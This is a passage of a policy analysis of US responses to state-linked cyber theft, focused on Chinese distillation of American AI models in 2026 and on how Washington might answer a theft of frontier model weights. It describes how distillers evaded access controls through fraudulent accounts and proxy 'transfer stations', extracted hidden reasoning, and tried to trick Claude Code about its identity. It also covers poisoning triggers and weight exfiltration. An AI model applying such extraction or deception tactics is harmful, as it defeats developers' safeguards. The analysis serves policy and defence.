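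Even that version has exceptions. In June 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid as a warning. Rogers considered Russia America's most capable opponent in cyberspace. But hidden malware does no damage until someone uses it, so this was more a threat than a counterattack. Restrictive rules on offensive cyber operations don't explain the legal response either. The Trump administration loosened those rules in August 2018 and still answered APT10 with criminal charges four months later.

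### Other aims of China policy

Presidents have usually wanted something else from Beijing when they had to respond to a theft. The Treasury held back sanctions over APT10 during trade talks, and the administration reportedly shelved sanctions on the MSS to protect the 2025 trade truce. Officials had already prepared a penalty in both cases, so neither lack of proof nor legal doubt is likely to have stopped them.

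Washington treated Russia more harshly over the SolarWinds hack than it treated China over the Exchange attack, which also supports this explanation. OODA Loop's *What is our China Cyber Indictment Endgame?* argues that trade may also be the best way to put pressure on China, and that the United States lacks this option with Iran and Russia because it trades little with either.

The United States had few economic interests to protect in North Korea or Russia, yet it responded to the Sony hack and NotPetya with only sanctions. US policy toward China therefore explains why China often faces a milder response than Russia, but not why the response to Russia stops at sanctions.

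### What was different about Iran

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone and, according to US officials, attacked ships near the Persian Gulf. The United States responded with a cyberattack on an Iranian database used to plan attacks on oil tankers. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, Atlantic Council, 2019) describes it as a limited operation that replaced air strikes or cruise missiles. The Washington Post called such retaliation a major shift from the Obama administration's preference for sanctions and indictments, and reported that officials were considering another round after a drone strike on Saudi oil facilities.

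Several things set this case apart from the Chinese thefts:

- Iran had used force, so the legal argument for responding was much stronger.
- The cyberattack was milder than the alternative. Against a government that had stolen files, it would have been harsher than the usual charges and sanctions.
- The database was helping Iran to attack ships, so damaging it could prevent further attacks. Damaging an MSS server does not recover a stolen design.
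- The United States had almost no trade with Iran to lose.

Iran's ability to strike back does not seem to have been decisive. It had already attacked American banks and a Las Vegas casino, and Kaminska cites a leaked document in which the NSA interpreted the bank attacks as retaliation for Western operations against Iran's nuclear programme. Washington accepted the risk of further attacks. China's hackers are more capable, though, and American officials believe some are already inside US power and water systems.

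One case is not enough to tell which difference mattered most. The Sony hack narrows it down a little, because North Korea was also a hostile country with little American trade, and its attack was also destructive. The clearest difference between the two cases is that Iran had shot down a military aircraft. Officials seem to have treated hacking, even destructive hacking, as less serious than the use of weapons. The American cyberattack on Iran brought no obvious lasting benefit. OODA Loop wrote in 2020 that reported American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea had not persuaded either country to change how it used its own hackers.

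### What experiments show about escalation

If cyberattacks seldom lead to war, American leaders may have been too cautious. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, a 2020 article, reports that academic studies using historical data, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation.

In one of the larger experiments, by Jensen and Valeriano, the polling firm YouGov presented a crisis to 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel between December 2018 and January 2019. The crisis was a territorial dispute between two invented, nuclear-armed rivals, which the researchers chose because it was likely to escalate. They randomly varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether participants could respond with a cyber operation. Even participants with more aggressive attitudes tended not to choose military force when they could respond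 through cyberspace. The researchers conclude that cyber operations offer an "offramp" from war.

An earlier project combined wargames with an online survey of 800 people. About 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic steps, and 18% wanted to escalate with offensive action, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). Players playing Beijing's leaders preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

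Government officials were even more cautious in wargames held between 2011 and 2016. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution found that they used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared nuclear escalation. The surveys suggest that the public, by contrast, sees a cyberattack as a way to avoid violence. Since officials make these decisions, Schneider's finding is more useful than the surveys for explaining American restraint.

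Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested the nuclear danger directly in a later game, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. The 580 players managed a crisis in which cyber weapons might affect nuclear forces. Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who were overconfident in their own cyber weapons posed the bigger danger, because they planned more aggressive strikes.

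None of this shows that retaliating against China would be safe. The survey respondents were not responsible for a country, and past responses were mostly mild, so they cannot show what would follow a harsh one. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, has criticised the claim that cyber operations calm crises as going beyond the evidence. Spying and preparation for sabotage also look alike to the victim. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* warns that a country might mistake spying for preparation for sabotage and strike first, especially if it found intruders in its nuclear command networks during a crisis.

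### Whether restraint was a sound choice

The legal and economic responses look weak only if harsher measures would have worked better. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) argues for restraint. Its main finding, as The Washington Post quoted it, is that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them". This suggests that officials worried too much about retaliation, but also that they had much less reason to risk a cyberattack, since it was unlikely to deter further attacks.

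Cyberattacks are also a poor way to send a message. Schneider's slides for the research firm NSI (2018) report no evidence from wargames that they are an effective signal, partly because the target may not connect the damage with the reason for it. A threat to use a particular cyber weapon is hard to make credible, because describing the weapon helps the target block it. Clapper told senators in 2017 that other tools had usually done more to change opponents' behaviour. He also reported some reduction in Chinese hacking of American companies since the 2015 pledge, although most of the decline came before the pledge.

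McCain argued that hostile governments had learned from the lack of consequences that attacking the United States was worth the risk. Officials involved in the decisions have conceded some of this about Russia. Clapper wrote in his memoirs that the response to Russia's interference in the 2016 election was not "commensurate" with what it had done. These are good arguments for heavier penalties, but the penalties need not be cyberattacks. Sanctions on the large Chinese companies that use stolen technology would hurt China more than a damaged server would, and the United States has used them very little.

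Some responses may also be missing from the record. Defense One's *China Is the Leading Suspect in OPM Hack, US Says* (2015) pointed out that the public might never learn of an American cyberattack in response to the OPM hack. Kaminska thinks a significant one would probably come to light, because malware tends to spread and security companies look for it. This reasoning applies to self-spreading malware like NotPetya, but much less to an operation that quietly deletes files from one ministry's server. The table is therefore stronger evidence of what Washington was willing to do openly than of what it did in secret.

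### Which explanations survive

Fear of retaliation and the absence of physical violence best explain why the United States did not respond with open cyberattacks. This explanation fits Russia and North Korea as well as China. Iran is an exception, as the explanation would predict, because it had used weapons. Washington's other goals in its China policy best explain why it withheld sanctions it had prepared.

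The United States was lenient over the OPM breach because it conducts espionage too, and this probably also contributed to its mild response to Salt Typhoon. The law rules out using force in response to theft, but it allows more cyber operations than Washington has openly used. The damage from theft appears slowly, proof arrives late, and companies are reluctant to cooperate, but these problems mostly affect which cases prosecutors bring and when.

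The two main explanations are hard to separate in any single Chinese case, because China is both a major trading partner and a very capable opponent. They do lead to different expectations if a trade truce collapsed, because officials would then have less reason to withhold sanctions on the MSS, but American power stations would be as exposed as before.

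## The response to Chinese distillation of American AI models

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their AI models largely by distilling American ones. The companies had collected the models' answers rather than copied their weights, but this is the closest Washington has come to having to respond to the taking of a frontier model's capabilities. By early December it did not appear to have sanctioned or blacklisted any of the six over distillation.

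### How the companies collected the answers

American developers restrict access to their models by region and forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models. A Chinese company that wants millions of answers therefore has to hide its identity. The September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), describes a grey market of middlemen called "transfer stations", which pass on requests so that the developer cannot trace them. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

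They then trained their own models on the answers to improve skills such as programming and step-by-step reasoning. One of them, MiniMax, also tried to trick Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

### Why lawyers doubt that this is theft

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains why existing intellectual property law is poorly suited to distillation. Copyright does not protect text that an AI system wrote without enough human involvement, and a distiller never sees the developer's code, so cannot copy it. Distilling a model does not copy a patented method either. Trade secret law requires the owner to have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but developers provide their models' answers to anyone with an account.

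The trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained something that ordinary customers cannot see. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. In September the agencies listed extracting reasoning among the companies' tactics, and Anthropic made a similar allegation in October. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has shown publicly how much hidden reasoning the companies obtained.

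The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, is more promising for prosecutors. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms of service has generally not been enough to violate it. But a company that returns under a false name after a developer has cut it off may be bypassing an actual barrier to access. Sokhansanj cites an appeals court decision that upheld the hacking convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

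The government has also weakened its own case. On 1 September, the Justice Department told the court in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, other agencies called Chinese training on American models' answers malicious. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that these positions are inconsistent. They would be consistent if the agencies objected only to the use of false accounts. But the agencies also object to the loss of "proprietary functionalities and capabilities", which makes the answers themselves sound like property.

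These doubts limit PAIPA sanctions more than Entity List designations, because PAIPA sanctions depend on the theft of a trade secret, while a designation requires only a risk to American security or foreign policy.

### From the first disclosures to the May summit

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns.

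On 23 April the White House released a memorandum known as NSTM-4, signed by its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios. It accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the administration committed itself to four things:

- telling American AI companies who was trying to distill their models and how;
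- helping those companies coordinate their defences;
- working with them on best practices;
- exploring "a range of measures" to hold the foreign companies accountable.

Only the last promise concerned penalties, and it did not commit anyone to imposing them. The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

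Antitrust law complicated the second promise. Rival developers need to exchange details of suspicious accounts quickly, but their lawyers worry about how much competitors may share. Just Security proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassure them with a statement like the one the agencies issued in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information.

A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would work in four steps:

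1. Within 180 days, officials would identify the foreign companies that had carried out "extraction attacks" on American frontier models and the middlemen who had supplied fraudulent accounts.
2. They would put the attackers on a public list, report to Congress 30 days later and update the findings annually for three years.
3. The committee that runs the Entity List would decide by majority vote whether to add each company.
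4. The president could freeze the companies' American assets under emergency powers, but would not have to.

The bill defines the attacks itself, so it avoids the question of whether distillation is theft of a trade secret. It also gives the president more discretion than PAIPA does, which requires either sanctions or a formal waiver. Just Security describes that discretion as leverage, because the president could postpone sanctions or offer to drop them if a company stopped. But a president who wanted to protect a trade truce could leave a listed company unpunished indefinitely.

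The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Just Security expected that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating on 3 December. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate, milder bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance for companies, as Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

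During President Trump's trip to China in May, Anthropic published a policy paper that called distillation a key challenge in US-China competition. Trump said afterwards that the United States does the same things as China, which made hacking and spying sound like a less serious grievance.

In June it emerged that the Entity List committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid tension with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, so they could have imposed this penalty without settling whether distillation was theft.

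### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, an advanced Anthropic model, to build K3 (Johnson (2026), *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, SiliconANGLE reported on 21 July (*US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026)).

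Sanctions could have hurt Moonshot, but they could not have removed K3 from circulation, because people outside the company already had copies. Sanctions would have the same limit if a thief published stolen weights.

### The September advisory

In early September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

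The agencies wrote that the companies had likely acted "with Chinese government awareness" and, in a later passage, "with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither phrase means that Beijing ordered, paid for or helped with the campaigns. The accusation is therefore weaker than the one against APT10 in 2018, when allied governments held the MSS responsible. It also does not amount to a claim that China broke the 2015 pledge, because a government can know what a company is doing without supporting it.

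The advisory gives more detail about methods and models than about evidence, and its dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later updated both R1 and V3, which could explain part of the mismatch. The error does not refute the wider accusation, but a defence lawyer would raise it in court.

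The agencies announced no penalties. They advised American developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, compare evidence with one another, and "subtly alter" the answers suspected distillers receive so that the collected data is less useful. These measures are a form of deterrence by denial, and the companies can carry out most of them without the government.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October by stopping users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that could help them extract a model's reasoning.

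These defences seem to have had some effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A single source is weak evidence, but no US government penalty is known to have had as much effect.

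### Blacklistings for other reasons

Zhou found in mid-October that the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. Alibaba has since come closest, but its subsidiary was listed over chip diversion. On 24 November the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, along with six companies linked to Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm. Officials said there was a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced AI chips to unauthorised users, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) reported that officials would normally refuse licences to supply the seven companies.

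In June, three months before the advisory, the government had also added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). That listing included the carmaker BYD, which nobody had accused of distilling AI models.

### The November rule on access to chips

American export rules had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

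A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows that gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips can supply. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

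BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions. The government did not present it as a response to distillation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The Treasury, whose secretary had threatened sanctions in July, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. The Treasury's role is weak evidence of a connection to distillation, since Wiley Rein described the rule as "long-awaited".

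Whatever its purpose, the rule affects some of the same companies, because a distiller needs chips to train a model on the answers it collects. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. The rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027.

The rule also formally removed an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The classification could have given prosecutors an extra charge against someone who sent stolen weights abroad.

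### Beijing's position

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November. They have a point. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and AI companies generally do this to one another. Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The American complaint is more convincing about the fraudulent accounts and the scale of the distillation.

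China has also threatened to retaliate against AI-related penalties. It promised "necessary measures" after the October sanctions on Zhisuan and its backers, but then extended the trade truce. It would have much more reason to retaliate if Alibaba or DeepSeek were penalized, and could do so by restricting critical mineral exports again.

### Whether to impose sanctions

Just Security proposes that Washington escalate in phases, first putting the responsible companies on the Entity List, then using emergency powers to impose intermediate penalties, and freezing the companies' American assets if those measures fail. It argues mainly that private defences cannot deter the companies, because they gain a great deal and risk very little. AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) likewise argued in October that the administration already had several tools.

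Just Security also acknowledges the drawbacks. American cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and an asset freeze could create legal problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Other Chinese developers can learn from published models and methods, so sanctions on six companies would not stop the extracted capabilities from spreading.

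Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation, and wants the government to first find out how much distillation helps Chinese developers. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, yet it is one of China's strongest developers. But those figures cover only the accounts Anthropic detected distilling its own models, and the agencies accuse DeepSeek of also distilling models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

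People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Z.AI's delay suggests that distillation matters to at least one company, but in the same month Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, and credited a new design for its performance. The evidence supports the view that distillation is a real advantage, but not the agencies' broader claim that it is the core of how all six companies develop models.

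### How the sequence compares with earlier cases

| Step | Earlier cases | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| A private company publishes evidence | Mandiant on Unit 61398, February 2013 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| The US government makes a formal public accusation | 15 months later, against PLA officers; four and a half months after Microsoft's disclosure in the Exchange case | About two months later, in NSTM-4 |
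| Officials threaten sanctions | August 2015, shortly before Xi's visit | July 2026, two months after Trump's visit |
| Officials hold back a penalty they have prepared | APT10 in 2018; the MSS in 2025 | DeepSeek's Entity List entry, approved in 2025 |
| Allies join the accusation | At least eleven countries over APT10 | None signed the September advisory |
| Prosecutors bring charges | The PLA officers, APT10 and others | None publicly known |

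Washington made its first accusation faster than in the earlier cases, probably because the developers could hand over their own records and officials did not have to prepare a case for a jury. Specific accusations took longer. The White House publicly accused Moonshot five months after Anthropic's disclosure, and the full list of six companies followed two months later.

The threat of sanctions achieved less than it had in 2015, when a leak shortly before Xi's state visit helped produce the pledge. Bessent made his threat after the summit, during a truce that Washington also wanted to preserve, and a month after the public learned that the administration was holding back DeepSeek's listing. Chinese officials therefore had good reason to doubt he would carry it out.

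## What the record predicts if a frontier model is stolen

A thief who copied an American model's weights would have the model itself, rather than the imitations Chinese companies got through distillation. Judging by the record, the US government would probably respond much as it did to earlier thefts, with charges, public blame and penalties on any companies it could connect to the stolen weights. That prediction is fairly safe if officials discover the theft late, but weaker if they catch the thieves in the act or if someone uses the stolen model in an attack.

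### How stolen weights differ from stolen designs

Fujian Jinhua could not mass-produce memory chips without American machines, and GE's test records would only have shortened a Chinese engine maker's research. A thief who steals model weights needs no factory, and with suitable chips can run the model within days and remove its safeguards. The owner also cannot get the weights back. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers. Someone posted them online about a week later, and Meta could not recall the copies. Llama was not a frontier model and the leak was not espionage, but a court order or sanction would not recover a model from a server in China either.

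The amount of hardware needed to run a stolen model depends on what the thief wants to do with it. The trillion-weight model described earlier fills two terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one working copy needs at least 25 chips. The export rule of November 2026 starts to apply at about 750 H100s, enough for up to 30 copies, each of which can handle many requests at once. Chip controls would therefore hardly affect a hacking unit, or a laboratory that wanted to study the model. They would matter much more to a company that wanted to serve millions of customers or put thousands of copies to work on AI research. Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that Russia would earn little by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price.

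Stolen models also become outdated quickly. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, matching a model two years later would take an eighth of the computing power. But the thief may gain lasting knowledge, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build the model.

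A government that stole a model would have good reason to use it secretly. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* points out that a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state published it or sold access. For example, the developer could train the model beforehand to respond in an unusual way to a specific phrase known only to the developer. If China kept the model to itself, investigators would have to prove the theft from traces on the developer's network.

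### China's mixed motives

Lohn testified in April 2026 that China's incentives to steal American AI were mixed. American companies are racing to build the most capable models regardless of cost, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes. China also blocks American AI services and, at the time of the testimony, had not bought any of the AI chips that Washington had recently made available to it.

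Chinese officials also have reason to distrust a foreign model. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can create a hidden trigger in a model. Code that leaked from Anthropic shortly before the testimony included a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A thief could not be sure that stolen weights were free of such traps.

Lohn thought, however, that the motives for theft were growing stronger. Anthropic was withholding Mythos, the best models were beginning to give hackers a practical advantage, and AI companies held a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which a spy could steal along with the model. Theft could also help Chinese industry and weaken American companies' position in world markets.

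The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the main danger is the theft of models that companies use internally but have not released. This is plausible, because a Chinese developer can distil a publicly available model but has no public access to an unreleased one.

No government or AI company has publicly reported that a state stole a frontier model's weights, and Lohn gave no example. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in April 2026 that "China is deliberately trying to steal AI models", according to the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. But he was welcoming the administration's measures against distillation.

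The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A victim may not notice the copying, or may keep quiet about it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

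### What a late penalty can still achieve

Linwei Ding first uploaded Google's files in May 2022. Counting from that upload, prosecutors charged him after 22 months, a jury convicted him after 44, and the State Department sanctioned his company after 53. If the same delays followed a theft of weights in December 2026, the State Department would impose sanctions in May 2031.

AI would have changed a great deal by then. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6 over a delay of *m* months. The last column below assumes that AI improves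 only half as fast.

| Step in the Ding case | Delay after the first theft | Date after a theft in December 2026 | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | 22 months | October 2028 | About 70 times | About 8 times |
| Conviction | 44 months | August 2030 | About 4,800 times | About 70 times |
| Sanctions | 53 months | May 2031 | About 27,000 times | About 160 times |

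The largest numbers assume a constant doubling rate and are not forecasts, since the rate could easily change before 2031. But AI did improve enormously during Ding's own 53 months. METR estimates that GPT-3.5, from March 2022, could do tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. By November 2026 the best public models could do tasks that take about 27 hours, some 2,700 times as long, although METR had switched to harder test tasks in the meantime.

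How far a stolen model is ahead of China's own models is a better measure of its worth to China than task length. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American models. If that gap held, Chinese developers would match a stolen public model in about six months without further help. An indictment after 22 months would come well over a year after that advantage had ended. An unreleased model would stay ahead for longer.

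The benefit could outlast the stolen model, however, if China used the model to speed up its own AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A few months of faster research would leave Chinese developers with better models of their own, even after the stolen one was obsolete. China would need many chips to get this benefit, so limits on chips are more useful than a late indictment.

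Ding's indictment was delayed mostly because the theft went undetected. About 19 of the 22 months passed before Google examined his uploads, and prosecutors charged him within three months of that. The sanctions could also have come sooner, because PAIPA does not require a conviction.

Late penalties can make the thief's next model harder to build by cutting off chips, investors and foreign customers, but they cannot restore the American developer's lead. Courts can also imprison an insider who is still within reach of US law enforcement, which may make other engineers more cautious, but a hacker in China who has already handed over the file has much less to lose.

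### An insider who leaves to found a company

If the engineer were still in the United States, prosecutors would very probably bring trade secret charges and win. They would probably add economic espionage charges only if they had messages or plans from the time of the theft that involved the Chinese government. ABC News reported in October that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of Ding's espionage convictions, so the standard of proof may change.

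The prison term could easily be longer than Ding's. Sentencing guidelines take intended losses into account, and a frontier model is worth far more than documents about data centres.

If the engineer had already reached China, Washington would probably still indict them and penalise the start-up, as it penalised Zhisuan, even during a trade truce. An Entity List designation could come faster than PAIPA sanctions because officials would not have to show that a theft had occurred.

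The response would be less certain if the engineer joined DeepSeek or Alibaba instead of founding a company. Washington has already held off on listing DeepSeek because it wanted to avoid tension with Beijing.

### An MSS hack found months later

This kind of theft has the most precedents, and they suggest a slow response. The developer or a security firm would disclose the intrusion, and the government would blame the MSS months later, as it did four and a half months after the Exchange hack was disclosed. The Treasury might sanction a contractor, as it did about four months after the press first reported Salt Typhoon's telecom intrusions. Charges against individual hackers could follow years later, probably without arrests.

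The US would be unlikely to sanction the MSS itself while the trade truce lasted, but the truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, so that could change quickly. Fewer allies might join the accusation than in 2021, since most would have no victims of their own.

If Beijing admitted the theft at all, it could also call it ordinary espionage. US officials would have a better case for a commercial penalty if a Chinese company later sold a product based on the stolen weights.

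New limits on chips would be a more fitting response to the theft than criminal charges or public statements, because China needs chips to run the model at scale. The administration might tighten its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, perhaps without presenting the change as a punishment.

### A theft caught in progress

A developer that notices the copying can stop it without waiting for the government, as T-Mobile did with Salt Typhoon. The time it has to act depends on how fast data can leave the network. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief can shorten the transfer by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which cuts the file to a quarter of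 its size but makes the model somewhat worse.

Stopping the transfer is worthwhile even late in the process, because a model with missing layers does not work. If the thieves had moved the file to a hijacked computer in the United States, the FBI could ask a judge for permission to seize or delete the file, as it did with the web shells on Exchange servers. Friendly governments could do the same on their own territory. The record strongly supports this part of the prediction, since the US government disabled hackers' tools even in a year when it avoided sanctioning the MSS.

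Once the stolen weights reached a server in China, only a cyber operation could delete them. No such operation is publicly known. But unlike in the earlier Chinese cases, a cyberattack would have a practical purpose, as it did against Iran in 2019.

The United States would have very little time to act, because the thieves could make a second copy within hours. To act in time, American hackers would already need to be inside the right Chinese network. The most likely public response is therefore seizures and clean-up in the United States. Of the four kinds of theft described here, this one is probably the most likely to lead to a secret operation.

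### A stolen model used in an attack

If someone used the stolen model in an attack, American leaders would respond mainly to the harm the attack caused. If the attackers only spied, the response would probably resemble the one to Salt Typhoon. If they destroyed data or disrupted businesses, the nearest precedents are North Korea's attack on Sony and Russia's NotPetya, both of which led to sanctions. An attack that killed people could count as an armed attack, which would give the United States a legal basis for using force. Nothing in the record on China is comparable, so the precedents are little help in predicting how the United States would respond to such an attack.

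Investigators would have trouble proving that an attack used the stolen model, just as they could not identify the model behind the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government. Lee also reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after using DeepSeek and other freely available models for some of the work. Because attackers can do so much with those models, Washington would also struggle to show that an attack had depended on a stolen one.

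Responsibility would be even less clear if the model leaked from the Chinese agency that stole it and criminals used the copy in an attack. Washington could blame Beijing for stealing the weights and failing to guard them, but it would have a poor case for treating the attack as China's own.

### The case for a harsher response

The main argument that weight theft would break the pattern is that a sufficiently powerful model could decide which country dominates. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for sole control of superintelligent AI before it succeeded, and that expecting this would deter each government from trying. The sabotage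 could start with covert interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical strikes.

MAIM is a theory about projects that threaten to give one country a decisive lead. Theft is not its trigger, but the theory can be extended to cover it. If American leaders believed that a stolen model would give China such a lead, they could not retrieve the weights, but they could try to disable the data centres running them. MAIM also assumes that rivals spy on one another's projects, because they need information about a project to sabotage it. Some Chinese espionage against American AI companies would therefore be a normal part of the arrangement, an implication that American officials would like less.

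In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of a fictional American company's most advanced model in early 2027, with help from an insider. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president then authorises cyberattacks to sabotage China's leading AI developer. The attacks do little serious damage, because China has moved much of its computing power to a well-protected site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

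The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of what a president would do. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote it, have since concluded that one of its main assumptions was too cautious. They calculate that AI is speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. A president who believed this would have a stronger motive to retaliate than any president had over stolen jet engine or memory chip technology.

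Official statements do treat American AI as a matter of national security:

- In October 2024 President Biden made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority.
- In January 2025 his administration brought the weights of advanced models under export controls, which the Trump administration later dropped.
- In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan told agencies to help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders.
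- In March 2026 Trump's cyber strategy promised to secure the AI models behind American leadership.

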